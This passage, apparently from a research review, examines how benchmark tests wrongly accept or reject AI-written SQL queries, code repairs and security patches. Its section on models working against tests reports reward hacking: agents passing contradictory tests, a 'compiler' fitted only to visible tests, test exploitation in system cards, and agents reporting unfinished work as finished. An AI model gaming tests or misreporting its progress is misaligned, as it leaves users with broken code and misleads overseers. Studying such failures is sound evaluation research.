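|---|---|
| Alice | 34 |
| aAlicegg | 35 |
| qwertyasdf | 24601 |
| gg-no-re | 33 |

Suppose the question asks for everyone aged 34 or over whose name contains "Alice". The reference query is:

```sql
SELECT name FROM People
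WHERE age >= 34 AND name LIKE '%Alice%'
```

The table exposes some mistakes but not others:

| Condition in the query | Rows returned | Same as the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| `age >= 34 AND name LIKE '%Alice%'` | Alice, aAlicegg | (reference) |
| `age > 34 AND name LIKE '%Alice%'` | aAlicegg | no |
| `age >= 34` | Alice, aAlicegg, qwertyasdf | no |
| `name LIKE '%Alice%'` | Alice, aAlicegg | yes |

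The last query ignores age. It passes because both people with "Alice" in their names happen to be old enough. Adding a row for an Alice aged 33 would expose the error, but adding rows for people with other names would not, however many were added.

Zhong and colleagues looked for databases that contain such rows. For each reference query, they made an average of 94 slightly altered versions by changing a number, swapping a comparison or dropping a condition, much as in mutation testing. They then generated 1,000 random databases for each layout of tables, mixing in values from the query and values close to them. They kept a database only if the reference query and an altered version returned different results on it but the same results on every database kept earlier. This left an average of 42 databases per query.

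They ran queries from 21 systems on these databases, using 1,034 questions from the Spider benchmark. On average, 6.5% of a system's queries matched the reference on the original database but differed from it on one of the new ones. For the hardest questions, 11.0% did. These percentages are of all queries, so the percentage of passing queries that were wrong is higher. If a system scored 70% on the original database, for example, 6.5 points would be about 9% of its passing queries.

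One well-chosen database per query might have been enough, since every verdict on the 21 systems stayed the same when the researchers used a single random database of this kind instead of the full set. They still recommend the full set because no single database separated the reference query from all its altered versions.

### Searching for a database that separates them

Random generation can miss a difference that depends on an exact coincidence, such as a dog whose age equals the average age of all the dogs. A solver can search for that coincidence directly. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) does this by applying bounded equivalence checking to queries. It represents each table as a few rows of unknown values and uses the solver to find values that make the two queries return different rows. If one query has the condition `id > 1` and the other has `id > 2`, the solver can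 find a table with one row, in which `id` is 2. SpotIt starts with one row per table and goes up to five. It runs both queries on any database it finds to confirm that the results differ.

The researchers collected queries from ten leading systems for 1,533 questions in BIRD, a widely used benchmark. SpotIt could analyse at least 93% of each system's passing queries and took less than four seconds on average to find a difference when it found one. The systems' accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points when it was measured by agreement with the reference query. It fell slightly further when the researchers tried the databases SpotIt had found for one system on the other systems' queries. CSC-SQL fell from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth. Of its 1,094 passing queries, 207 (19%) were not equivalent to the reference.

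Most of these differences were not the system's fault. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of them by hand, and in only 26% was the generated query the one at fault. Another 10% came from ambiguous questions, and in most of the sample the reference query was wrong. One question asked for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, where the codes `-` and `+-` both mean normal. The reference query contained this condition:

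```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

Its author meant to exclude both codes. But SQLite, the database software, treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the condition excludes only the first code. The mistake closely resembles the one in HumanEval's date checker. It went unnoticed because the correct query returns the same birthday on BIRD's database. None of the ten systems produced a query equivalent to this reference.

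If the sample of 50 is typical, about 5% of CSC-SQL's passing queries answer the question wrongly, not 19%. Counting the ambiguous questions as errors would raise this to 7%. Neither figure includes queries that repeat a mistake in the reference, because SpotIt finds no difference between such a query and the reference.

There is less evidence for newer systems and harder questions. On 135 questions from Spider 2.0, a more difficult benchmark, GPT-5 produced 57 passing queries, and SpotIt found that 8 of them differed from the reference. SpotIt could analyse only about half of the 57, so the true number may be higher.

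### What makes the gap easier to close

Someone can replace weak tests if they can generate new valid inputs, know the right output for each, and can tell from the task what counts as right. The three kinds of task differ in which of these is difficult.

Valid inputs are easiest to generate for short functions, since most take a few numbers, strings or lists. Even so, half of HumanEval's exercises needed hand-written conditions on their inputs. Contest inputs have to obey many rules at once, and Shi and colleagues found that 29% of the test inputs in CodeContests broke the rules of their problems. After they removed those inputs and corrected the checkers, the tests rejected only 1% of correct programs on problems with a single right answer, but still rejected 15% on problems with several. Database tables are easy for a computer to fill because each column has a defined type, but the resulting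 rows may make no sense. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a basketball database in which a random row could show team A winning with the lower score. Two queries that agree on every real game might differ on that row.

Programming contests have the best supply of correct answers. Thousands of people have submitted solutions to popular problems, a judge has already marked them, and 30 independent programs are unlikely to share a mistake. For a new problem, a simple program that tries every possibility can check a faster one on small inputs. AutoCode uses this method for the problems it invents. HumanEval and BIRD each had one reference answer per task, and researchers who tested these references found many errors in both. HumanEval's reference functions are short enough to rewrite, and Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164. Correcting a database query can be harder because it can require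 knowledge of the data, such as what a hospital means by `+-`.

Tasks are clearest in programming contests, where the problem statement must be precise enough to settle disputes between competitors. Everyday questions are often less precise, such as one in the BIRD benchmark that asks how many male patients met certain conditions. The reference query counts examinations and the generated query counts patients, but both return 2 on the benchmark's database. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider either reading acceptable, although "how many patients" seems to favour the generated query. Running both queries on more databases would show that the counts differ, but only the person who asked could say which one they wanted.

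Repairs to large projects are difficult in all of these ways. The issue is often vague, there is usually only one developer's fix to compare with, and a valid input may be an entire website configuration. These difficulties probably explain some of the disagreement among the SWE-bench audits. By contrast, two teams testing contest programs can check their verdicts against the same judge.

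## Are security fixes judged correct too easily?

A *vulnerability* is a bug that an attacker can exploit, for example to crash a server or read private data. Researchers who build tools to repair vulnerabilities usually accept a patch if the project's existing tests still pass and one known input that triggered the flaw no longer does. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, surveyed the field and found that most leading tools rely on this rule. Some benchmarks check only the known input.

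In C and C++ programs, "triggers the flaw" usually means that the program crashes or that a *sanitizer*, a tool that checks a running program for memory errors, reports one. Either can be detected without specifying what the program should do with the input instead.

### Stopping the crash and leaving the cause

Suppose a program stores lists, some of which have a title:

```python
def load(record):
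    record.count = len(record.items)
    if record.title:
        record.count += 1          # the fault: a title is not an item

def show(record):
    for i in range(record.count):
        print(record.items[i])     # the crash
```

For a list with a title and two items, the count is 3, and `show` asks for a third item that doesn't exist. Python stops with an error, but a C program might go on to read whatever came next in memory. The existing tests use only lists without titles, and the known input is a titled list passed to `show`. A repair tool could change the loop:

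```python
    for i in range(min(record.count, len(record.items))):
```

The crash is gone and the tests pass, so the patch is correct by the usual rule. But the count is still 3. Another function that uses the count, such as one that exports the list, can still read past the end, and a page that displays the number of items will show the wrong number. The right fix is to stop counting the title.

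*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real patch with the same defect. The compiler of mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, prepared some function arguments wrongly, and the program crashed later when another component read them. An agent added a check where the crash happened but left the compiler unchanged. Similar functions could still crash, and some calls that didn't crash used the wrong arguments.

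Agents often patch the place where the crash appears. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the known input from causing a crash in 97.3% of the 300 tasks in the SEC-bench benchmark. In 92 of those tasks, the developers' own fix was outside the functions running when the program crashed. Codex still changed one of those functions in 64% of the 92 tasks.

### Grading with the developers' new tests

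Developers who fix a vulnerability often add a test that runs the known input and also checks the result. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, PVBench, from 209 vulnerabilities in 20 C and C++ projects that had such tests. They ran three repair tools on it, each with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, five times per vulnerability. Of the 2,952 patches accepted under the usual rule, 1,250 (42%) failed the developers' new tests. The failure rate ranged from 32% to 50% across the six combinations of tool and model. For 28% of the vulnerabilities, the tools produced accepted patches, but all of them failed the new tests.

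One of the vulnerabilities was in PHP's `range` function, which makes a list of the values between two endpoints. If one endpoint is a number and the other is text, PHP should treat both as numbers. A faulty check sent some of these calls to code meant only for text, and PHP crashed. The developers corrected the check, while a repair tool made the function stop with an error. Both patches prevent the crash and pass the old tests. But the tool's patch fails the developers' new test, where the correct result is a list of ten numbers.

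Yu and colleagues compared the 1,250 failing patches with the developers' fixes and sorted them into three groups:

- 680 (54%) changed the right part of the program but broke its specification, as the `range` patch did.
- 515 (41%) changed a different function from the one the developers changed, which the researchers took to mean that the tool had misjudged the cause.
- 55 (4%) used poor coding practice, such as an overflow check that a C++ compiler is allowed to remove.

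The tests may also have rejected some sound patches. Developers usually write these tests by running the fixed program on the known input and recording what it does, which can include the exact wording of an error message. One test for the Python interpreter requires a `TypeError`, so a patch that safely refused the same input with a different type of error would fail. The different error would be a real fault only if users had reason to rely on a `TypeError`. PHP's documentation makes clear what users can rely on for `range`, but other projects may not have such clear documentation. The researchers' three groups are all kinds of fault, so their figures don't show how often a sound patch failed an over-specific test.

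They also read the 1,702 patches that passed the new tests. About 74% were equivalent to the developers' fix, and another 16% were correct but slower or clumsier. The remaining 172 (10%) were wrong. Some deleted the safety check that had been failing, and others reserved far more memory than the program needed, so that a faulty index would stay within bounds.

### Many inputs instead of one

Shen and colleagues tested patches on many more inputs. Their benchmark, PatchBench, has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, chosen because the developers' fix lies outside the functions running when the program crashes. They moved each old vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, so that an agent couldn't simply reproduce a fix it had seen in training. They also prepared a reference patch for each task by hand and dropped tasks where the developers' fix had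 missed the cause.

For each task, they fuzzed for twenty minutes, partly with inputs close to the known one. A patch had to prevent a crash on every input that crashed the vulnerable program but not the reference version. On harmless inputs, it had to cause no memory errors and produce the same output as the reference. It also had to pass the project's tests.

| Agent | Stops the known input | Passes every check |
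|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 45.3% |

Checking only the known input inflated the average score by a factor of 1.83. It also put agents in the wrong order. GPT-5 stopped far more of the known inputs than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

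The usual rule would have inflated the scores less, because it includes the project's tests. Agents passed those tests on 80% of tasks on average, so their average score under the usual rule could be at most 80%. When the researchers dropped only the comparison of outputs, the average score rose by 8.1 points to about 53%. The usual rule is weaker than the remaining checks, so the average score under it would be at least that high. The usual rule would therefore have inflated the average score by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.8. The inflation would probably be lower on a typical set of vulnerabilities, because PatchBench contains only the kind for which a patch at the crash site is most likely to be wrong. That kind made up 92 of SEC-bench's 300 tasks.

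Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the known input but failed another check, 41 only added a guard near the crash. Other agents' patches removed the feature, as GenProg's often did. In nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, a tool called Buttercup deleted the block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

To test whether the output comparison was rejecting sound patches, Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that had failed only that check. None had fixed the vulnerability. AutoPatchBench, an earlier benchmark from Meta (2025), also compares what individual functions do, which is more likely to reject sound patches because two correct programs can reach the same output by different steps. PatchBench's checks also accepted some bad patches. About 7% of the accepted patches from Codex, and a similar share from a tool called Atlantis, only partly fixed the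 cause of the vulnerability.

### What reviewers found

Expert reviewers found similar rates in patches from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran two simpler agents on the competition's vulnerabilities for comparison. Of the patches that passed all the automatic checks, reviewers judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%) to be wrong. Some of these patches capped the number of times an endless loop could repeat, without correcting what kept it going.

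The two top-scoring teams did better, with 16% and 21% of their submitted patches wrong. The more accurate systems tended to test patches on several inputs that trigger the bug, fuzz the patched program, or have a language model review the result.

Even fuzzing can miss differences that people notice. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared Codex with their own tool, Kumushi, in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*. The known inputs, the projects' tests and fuzzed variants did not distinguish between the two tools. Experts who didn't know which tool had written which patch preferred Kumushi's for 68 of 144 bugs and Codex's for 39, and rated the other 37 equal. A less preferred patch isn't necessarily wrong, but the experts judged that Codex had more often treated only the symptom.

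### Attacking each patch in turn

Fuzzing works best for flaws that cause crashes. Many others, such as a missing permission check, let an attacker do something forbidden while the program runs normally. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, used a language-model agent to search for ways past a patch:

1. An attacking agent reads a description of the flaw and writes an input that demonstrates it.
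2. A repairing agent changes the program until that input no longer works.
3. The attacking agent looks for another input that exploits the same flaw in the patched program.
4. If running the input confirms that it works, the repairing agent has to block it too. The two agents repeat this for up to four rounds.

The researchers tried this on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles. In 41 runs (41%), the attacking agent found another attack that worked after the patch had blocked the original input. Some of these may have been slightly altered versions of the old attack, because the software confirmed that each one worked but not that it was distinct. With three other models, the share ranged from 31% to 47%.

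To measure the final patches, the researchers wrote their own attacks and kept them from both agents. The official fixes stop 324 of these and miss another 66, which concern 40 of the vulnerabilities. This table gives the average share that the agents' patches blocked:

| What the repairing agent had | Attacks the official fix stops | Attacks the official fix misses |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the flaw | 78.1% | 42.1% |
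| Also one working attack | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Also new attacks on each patch | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last step measures the effect of continuing the attack, which added 3.8 points in one column and 15.4 in the other and didn't lower the score for any vulnerability. Iranmanesh and colleagues instead emphasise the difference between the first and last rows. The effect of supplying a single working attack was too small to distinguish from chance. The full method cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for repair from the description alone.

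The last column also shows that developers' fixes can be incomplete. In 2016 the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, added a check to keep unpacked files inside the chosen folder. The check compared folder paths as plain text, so it missed some cases, and the project didn't correct it for more than nine years. A patch that copied the 2016 fix exactly would have left the same gap, and a test that took its expected results from that fix could not have exposed the gap.

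### When the test demands one particular fix

Tests based on a developer's fix can also make repair tools look worse than they are. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with runnable tests for 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python. For 192 of them, the test for the flaw came from public material, mainly tests that developers had added with their fixes. The researchers wrote the other 38. They accepted a test if it failed before the official fix and passed afterwards, but such a test can still be so specific to that fix that it rejects other correct ones. The best agent solved 23.0% of the tasks.

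In a July 2026 update to the project's page, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2025), the same team acknowledged that some tests were tied too closely to particular fixes. They rewrote those tests to check whether an attacker could still exploit the flaw. They also made the tests stricter about the flaw itself, so some of the official fixes may no longer pass.

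Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solves 83.9% of the revised tasks. The rise from 23.0% doesn't show how many correct patches the old tests had rejected, because the models had also become much stronger. Running the same patches on both the old and revised versions would show how many.

PVBench's tests have the same origin as the ones Wei and colleagues had to revise. Some of the 1,250 patches that failed PVBench's tests are therefore probably sound, and there could be many of them.

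### Is it worse than for ordinary bugs?

The usual rule for security patches accepts more wrong patches than SWE-bench's rule for ordinary bugs, mainly because it requires less. SWE-bench's rule includes the developers' new tests, so it would have rejected PVBench's 1,250 failing patches.

The fairer comparison is with the PVBench patches that passed the developers' tests. Reviewers found 10% of these wrong, close to the PatchDiff study's estimate of about 11% for SWE-bench Verified. The match may be partly luck, because the tools and projects were different and more thorough searches of SWE-bench patches found more errors. But these figures don't suggest that security patches are much more likely to be wrong than other patches when both face similar tests.

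A mistake left in a security patch is likely to do more harm than one left in an ordinary bug fix. Users run into the inputs that trigger an ordinary bug only by accident, so a patch that handles 99% of those inputs removes most of the trouble. With a security bug, an attacker can search for the other 1% and needs to find only one such input.

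## What happens when a model works or trains against the tests?

Coding agents can't see SWE-bench's grading tests, but in everyday work they can usually run a project's tests and revise their code until it passes. Developers also train language models by rewarding code that passes tests. In both cases, the test results shape the code that the tests are then used to check, as they did for GenProg.

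When a model works or trains against tests, a wrong program can pass because the model made a mistake the tests miss, or because it kept revising until the visible tests passed without solving the rest of the task. In the worst case, the model wrote code to satisfy the tests instead of the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, similarly separates passes caused by gaps in the tests from passes an agent gets by exploiting the grading. Researchers can't always tell from the finished code which of these happened, so they compare what models write under different conditions.

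### Revising a patch until it passes

A new bug report rarely comes with a test, so many repair systems have a model write one. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the model then revises its patch to pass that test. For each of the 449 tasks in TDD-Bench Verified, which come from SWE-bench Verified, one tool wrote a patch and another wrote a test, both using the same language model. If the patch failed the test, the model had up to 15 rounds to revise the patch, the test or both. The study then graded the result with the benchmark's own tests, which the model had not seen.

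| Model | Patches | Passed the generated test | Of these, failed the withheld tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | after revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | after revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The overall rates rose only slightly because revision left most of the patches unchanged. Of the 22 passing patches that revision added for each model, 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the withheld tests.

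Claude also solved seven additional tasks by revising its patches. Eight of its 22 new patches passed the withheld tests, but for one of those tasks the first patch had already been right. Revision also broke two patches that had been right, so the net gain was five tasks.

One of the failures was in Django, whose administration pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks instead of double ones. Simplified, the revised patch was:

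```python
try:
    return json.dumps(value)
except (TypeError, ValueError):
    return empty_value_display
```

The generated test covered only `{"foo": "bar"}`, which this code handles correctly. But some Python values have no JSON equivalent, such as a dictionary that uses a pair of strings as a key. Django's own test checks that the page still shows these in Python's notation. The revised patch instead displays them as if the field were empty.

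The models may have fitted their code to the visible test, but the tasks may also have been harder. The models revised a patch only if the first attempt had failed, and the resampling experiments showed that late passes are less trustworthy even when a model gets no information from its failures. Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the test and the debugging information, and telling the models only whether their patches had passed. Of the new passing patches, 8 of Claude's 14 and 11 of GPT-4o's 16 still failed the withheld tests. These numbers are small, but they suggest that reading the test wasn't the main cause.

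Finally, the researchers let the models revise their patches against the benchmark's real tests for each issue. Of the patches that passed those tests, 13 of Claude's 223 (6%) and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11%) broke existing features. These rates are lower partly because, once a model had used the real tests, the researchers could grade its patch only with the tests of existing features, which can't show whether the patch fixed the whole issue.

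### Would the check have passed anyway?

When the same model writes a patch and its test, both can contain the same misunderstanding. A model that assumes every password is a string may leave `str()` out of its Django patch and then test the patch only with strings. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes the tests and another revises the code but cannot change the tests. The paper acknowledges that the two agents can still misread the issue in the same way.

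Some checks don't test the bug at all. Suppose a function writes dates in the wrong language, and an agent "tests" its fix by checking that the function returns text. The check passes, but it would have passed before the fix too. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often this happens. They recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran after its first edit in 643 attempts at 110 repair tasks. They then ran each check again on the original buggy program and on the developer's fix. This table covers the 2,548 checks that had passed on the agent's patch and gave usable results on the other two versions:

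| On the buggy program | On the developer's fix | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | 1,007 (40%) |
| fails | fails | 370 (15%) |
| passes | passes | 1,141 (45%) |
| passes | fails | 30 (1%) |

The checks in the last two rows, 46% of the total, give no evidence of whether the agent fixed the bug. Those in the third row can still show that a patch hasn't broken something, so they are a problem mainly when an agent has no other evidence, as in 24% of ordinary attempts. The 370 checks in the second row distinguish the agent's patch from the buggy program, but they would reject the developer's fix, so anyone who reused them to grade other patches would reject correct ones.

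Xu and Wu then tried telling the agent, after each passing check, whether that check also passed on the buggy program. The share of attempts that ended without any check of the bug fell to 14%, compared with 21% when the agent got only a general reminder to consider what its checks covered. But the agent solved 67% of the tasks with this information and 66% with the reminder, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to Xu and Wu's summary, *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) also found that asking models to write more or fewer tests made no detectable difference to their repairs.

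An agent that detects that its check is useless still has to write a better one, which can be difficult. *WitnessGym* (2026) tested whether agents could demonstrate bugs by running code. OpenAI's Codex, the best of the six agents tested, succeeded in 69% of cases.

### Building a large program against visible tests

An agent that writes a whole program may run the same visible tests many times. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to write, from a 1,500-line reader for JSON files to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents received a written specification and visible tests of individual features, and hidden tests then checked those features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query.

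Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs. Giving the agents more rounds to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew.

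Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is supposed to measure. Their usage includes ordinary mistakes, such as when two features work separately but fail together because the programmer never planned how they would share data. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as we would expect if many of the failures came from lack of skill. A mistake is a less likely explanation for one 2,900-line "compiler" that worked only on the inputs in the visible tests.

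Similar failures appeared in *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built or improved other AI agents to meet a customer's requirement. The coding agents often fitted their work to the cases they could see, and some reported finishing work that their own records showed was unfinished.

### When the tests contradict the task

Making the tests wrong is one way to find out whether a model will write code just to pass them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters tests from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, so that they conflict with the written task. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong. In the other, two tests require different results for the same input. The model is told to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if the tests are faulty. It can pass only by disregarding these instructions, so the share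 of tasks it passes is its "cheating rate".

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On contest problems with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%.

The benchmark measures what a model does when correct code keeps failing, which also happens outside the experiment whenever a project has a faulty test. The model had no honest way to pass and up to ten chances to try. On an ordinary task, it can usually pass by solving the problem, so these figures don't mean that half of GPT-5's ordinary passes were dishonest.

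Repeated feedback made the behaviour more common. Across all the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised its rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised the models' pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%.

On short problems, it helped a great deal to tell the models what to do about a faulty test. On contest problems with contradictory tests, the share of problems GPT-5 passed fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest, and o3's share fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions told the models to pass all the tests as well as follow the specification, but both models still passed more than 85% of the problems without the request to pass the tests.

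On the larger SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting the models end the task and ask for human help worked better for OpenAI's models. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced the rate to almost zero, because a model couldn't pass without knowing the wrong answer the tests required. It also lowered the models' scores on ordinary tasks.

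Newer models seem to do this less often, but developers measure it on their own tasks, so their rates aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems and published the results in the model's 2026 system card, a safety and capability report. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, the model exploited the tests on 37.5% of the problems, and on 20.0% when told not to. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

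OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, reports a larger improvement on a related measure. When a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model that stays within its permitted limits could still write code that only satisfies the tests.

### Rewarding every pass

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by trial and error. The model writes several programs for a task, the tests mark each one 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and training makes programs like the successful ones more likely. GRPO, a common method, weights each program by

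(r − μ) / σ

where r is the program's mark, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the marks for that task. If three of eight programs pass, each of the three gets a weight of about +1.29 and each of the other five gets −0.77. A wrong program among the three gets the same +1.29 as a correct one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

Suppose that on one task, 20% of a model's programs are correct, 8% are wrong but pass the tests, and 72% fail. If training makes every passing program more common by the same factor until none fail, 71% of the programs will be correct and 29% wrong, the same limit that resampling reaches. The model will be right more often than before, but the chance that a wrong program passes will have risen from 10% to 100%, so these tests will no longer detect any of its mistakes.

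In real training, the proportions can change. If wrong answers that pass are easier to produce than right ones, the model may come to produce mostly those. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed this by training small models to add and subtract decimals while planting errors in the program that checked the answers. Random errors only slowed the training, as did consistently rejecting correct answers written in a particular format. Consistently accepting certain wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, nearly all wrong answers passed by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing a certain word, accuracy stalled with one word and fell almost to zero with another.

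The errors in that experiment followed simple rules that a model could easily learn to exploit, but ordinary gaps in a code test suite may be harder to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 MBPP exercises, rewarding it either for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, or for passing roughly a hundred extra tests from MBPP+. After 400 steps, the model trained on the extra tests scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on new exercises, which is not a detectable difference.

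Many wrong programs still earned rewards by passing the original tests. Zhang examined 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that about 48% were faulty. The rate of these false passes did not rise during training, and the untrained model had already made the same mistakes. In two other small models, the rate stayed flat or fell. Training seems to have rewarded errors the models already made without teaching them to look for gaps in the tests.

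Training a model to pass tests can also change it in ways that the tests don't measure. *PreciseCoder* (2026) describes a small model trained to repair programs and rewarded only for passing the tests. During training, its average repair grew from about four edited lines to eight. The model left 31% of bug-free programs unchanged at the start of training, but only 21% near the end.

All these experiments used small models, and larger ones may find more ways to pass the tests without solving the task. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on large coding tasks could teach frontier models to get round the tests instead of improving their code.

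### Do stronger tests train better models?

Adding tests to a training set stops some wrong programs from earning a reward, but the model may keep writing them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, studied this with SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks for training agents. They gathered 1,854 different passing patches from a 9-billion-parameter model. Two language models judged the patches, and a patch counted as wrong only if both rejected it and running a counterexample showed that it broke existing behaviour. This rule counted 26% of the patches as wrong, but it misses incomplete fixes.

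The researchers turned the counterexamples into new tests for 143 of 512 training tasks, then trained the model once with them and once without. The new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing. On the 143 tasks, training with the new tests lowered the pass rate by about 13 percentage points. But the pass rate fell almost as much when the researchers applied the new tests afterwards to patches from the model trained without them. Evidently, the two models wrote much the same code, and the pass rate fell because the new tests were stricter.

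On new tasks, the model trained with the extra tests scored 0.1 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, differences that could be due to chance. Removing or repairing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes improved the scores more clearly, by 2.4 and 2.7 points.

Other researchers have had more success with stronger tests. Shi and colleagues report that training on CodeHacker's tests improved models' scores on contest problems. Zhang and colleagues cite another project, Arctic-SWE, in which stronger tests for 4,889 repair tasks also raised scores. Arctic-SWE strengthened the tests for far more tasks, which could explain the different result. But it trained each model only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

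Imperfect tests can still be useful. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained on tests written by another language model improved about as much as one trained on trusted tests. But adding tests can also do harm. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes generated tests that caught wrong programs but were so slow that most correct programs failed too.

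The SWE-Gym experiment may have missed a benefit of the extra tests. They were meant to make the model write fewer wrong patches that pass, but the SWE-bench tests used to grade it also accept many wrong patches. If training had replaced some of those patches with correct ones, the score would have stayed the same.

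## Do tests also reject correct answers?

Tests do reject correct answers, and adding more tests can't fix this. In the SWE-Gym training experiment, removing or repairing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes helped the model more clearly than adding tests did. False rejections also lower benchmark scores and make repair tools discard good patches. They are harder to prove than false acceptances, because one failing input can show that an accepted patch is wrong, but when a patch fails a test, someone has to decide whether the task required what the test checks.

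### Why a correct patch fails

Most tests in bug-fixing benchmarks come from the change that originally fixed the bug. The developers meant them to confirm that one fix, so they can depend on details that another programmer has no way of knowing. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give an example from Django, where a form for choosing a date crashed if a request contained an enormous year. The issue asks only that the crash stop. In outline:

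```python
# developer's fix
except OverflowError:
    return "0-0-0"

# another reasonable fix
except OverflowError:
    return f"{year}-{month}-{day}"
```

The second version returns the values the user submitted, as the form already does for other invalid dates, but it fails because the test expects exactly "0-0-0". Tests can also reject correct answers by requiring a name that the task doesn't state, such as `get_annotation` in the pylint task. The PATCHEVAL team had to rewrite security tests that were tied to particular fixes.

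Sometimes the task description leaves out a whole requirement that the tests check. Sympy's function `nthroot_mod` failed to return zero as a root of certain equations. The developer's change fixed this and two other issues, and the tests cover all three, but the SWE-bench task describes only the first. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

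Longer instructions don't always stop tests from rejecting correct answers. SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each issue, and one task's list required agents to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two agents did so and reported `Sample.app`. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* explains that the test accepts only `Sample` because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending.

A patch can also fail for reasons unrelated to its code. The same review of SWE-bench Pro discarded 16 tasks because their lists of required tests named a whole file, so any unrelated failure in that file counted against the patch. In other cases, the test runner started up to 128 processes for a small file and crashed before running any tests. In 44 runs, an agent had edited files that the hidden tests also needed to change, so the grader could not install the tests. The research organisation Epoch AI reports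 on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that it leaves 16 of that benchmark's 500 tasks out of its own runs because they don't run reliably on its machines. Some need internet access, for example.

### 138 tasks that a model kept failing

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It chose them because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82:

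- In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. OpenAI calls these tests *narrow*.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. OpenAI calls these *wide*.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous problems.

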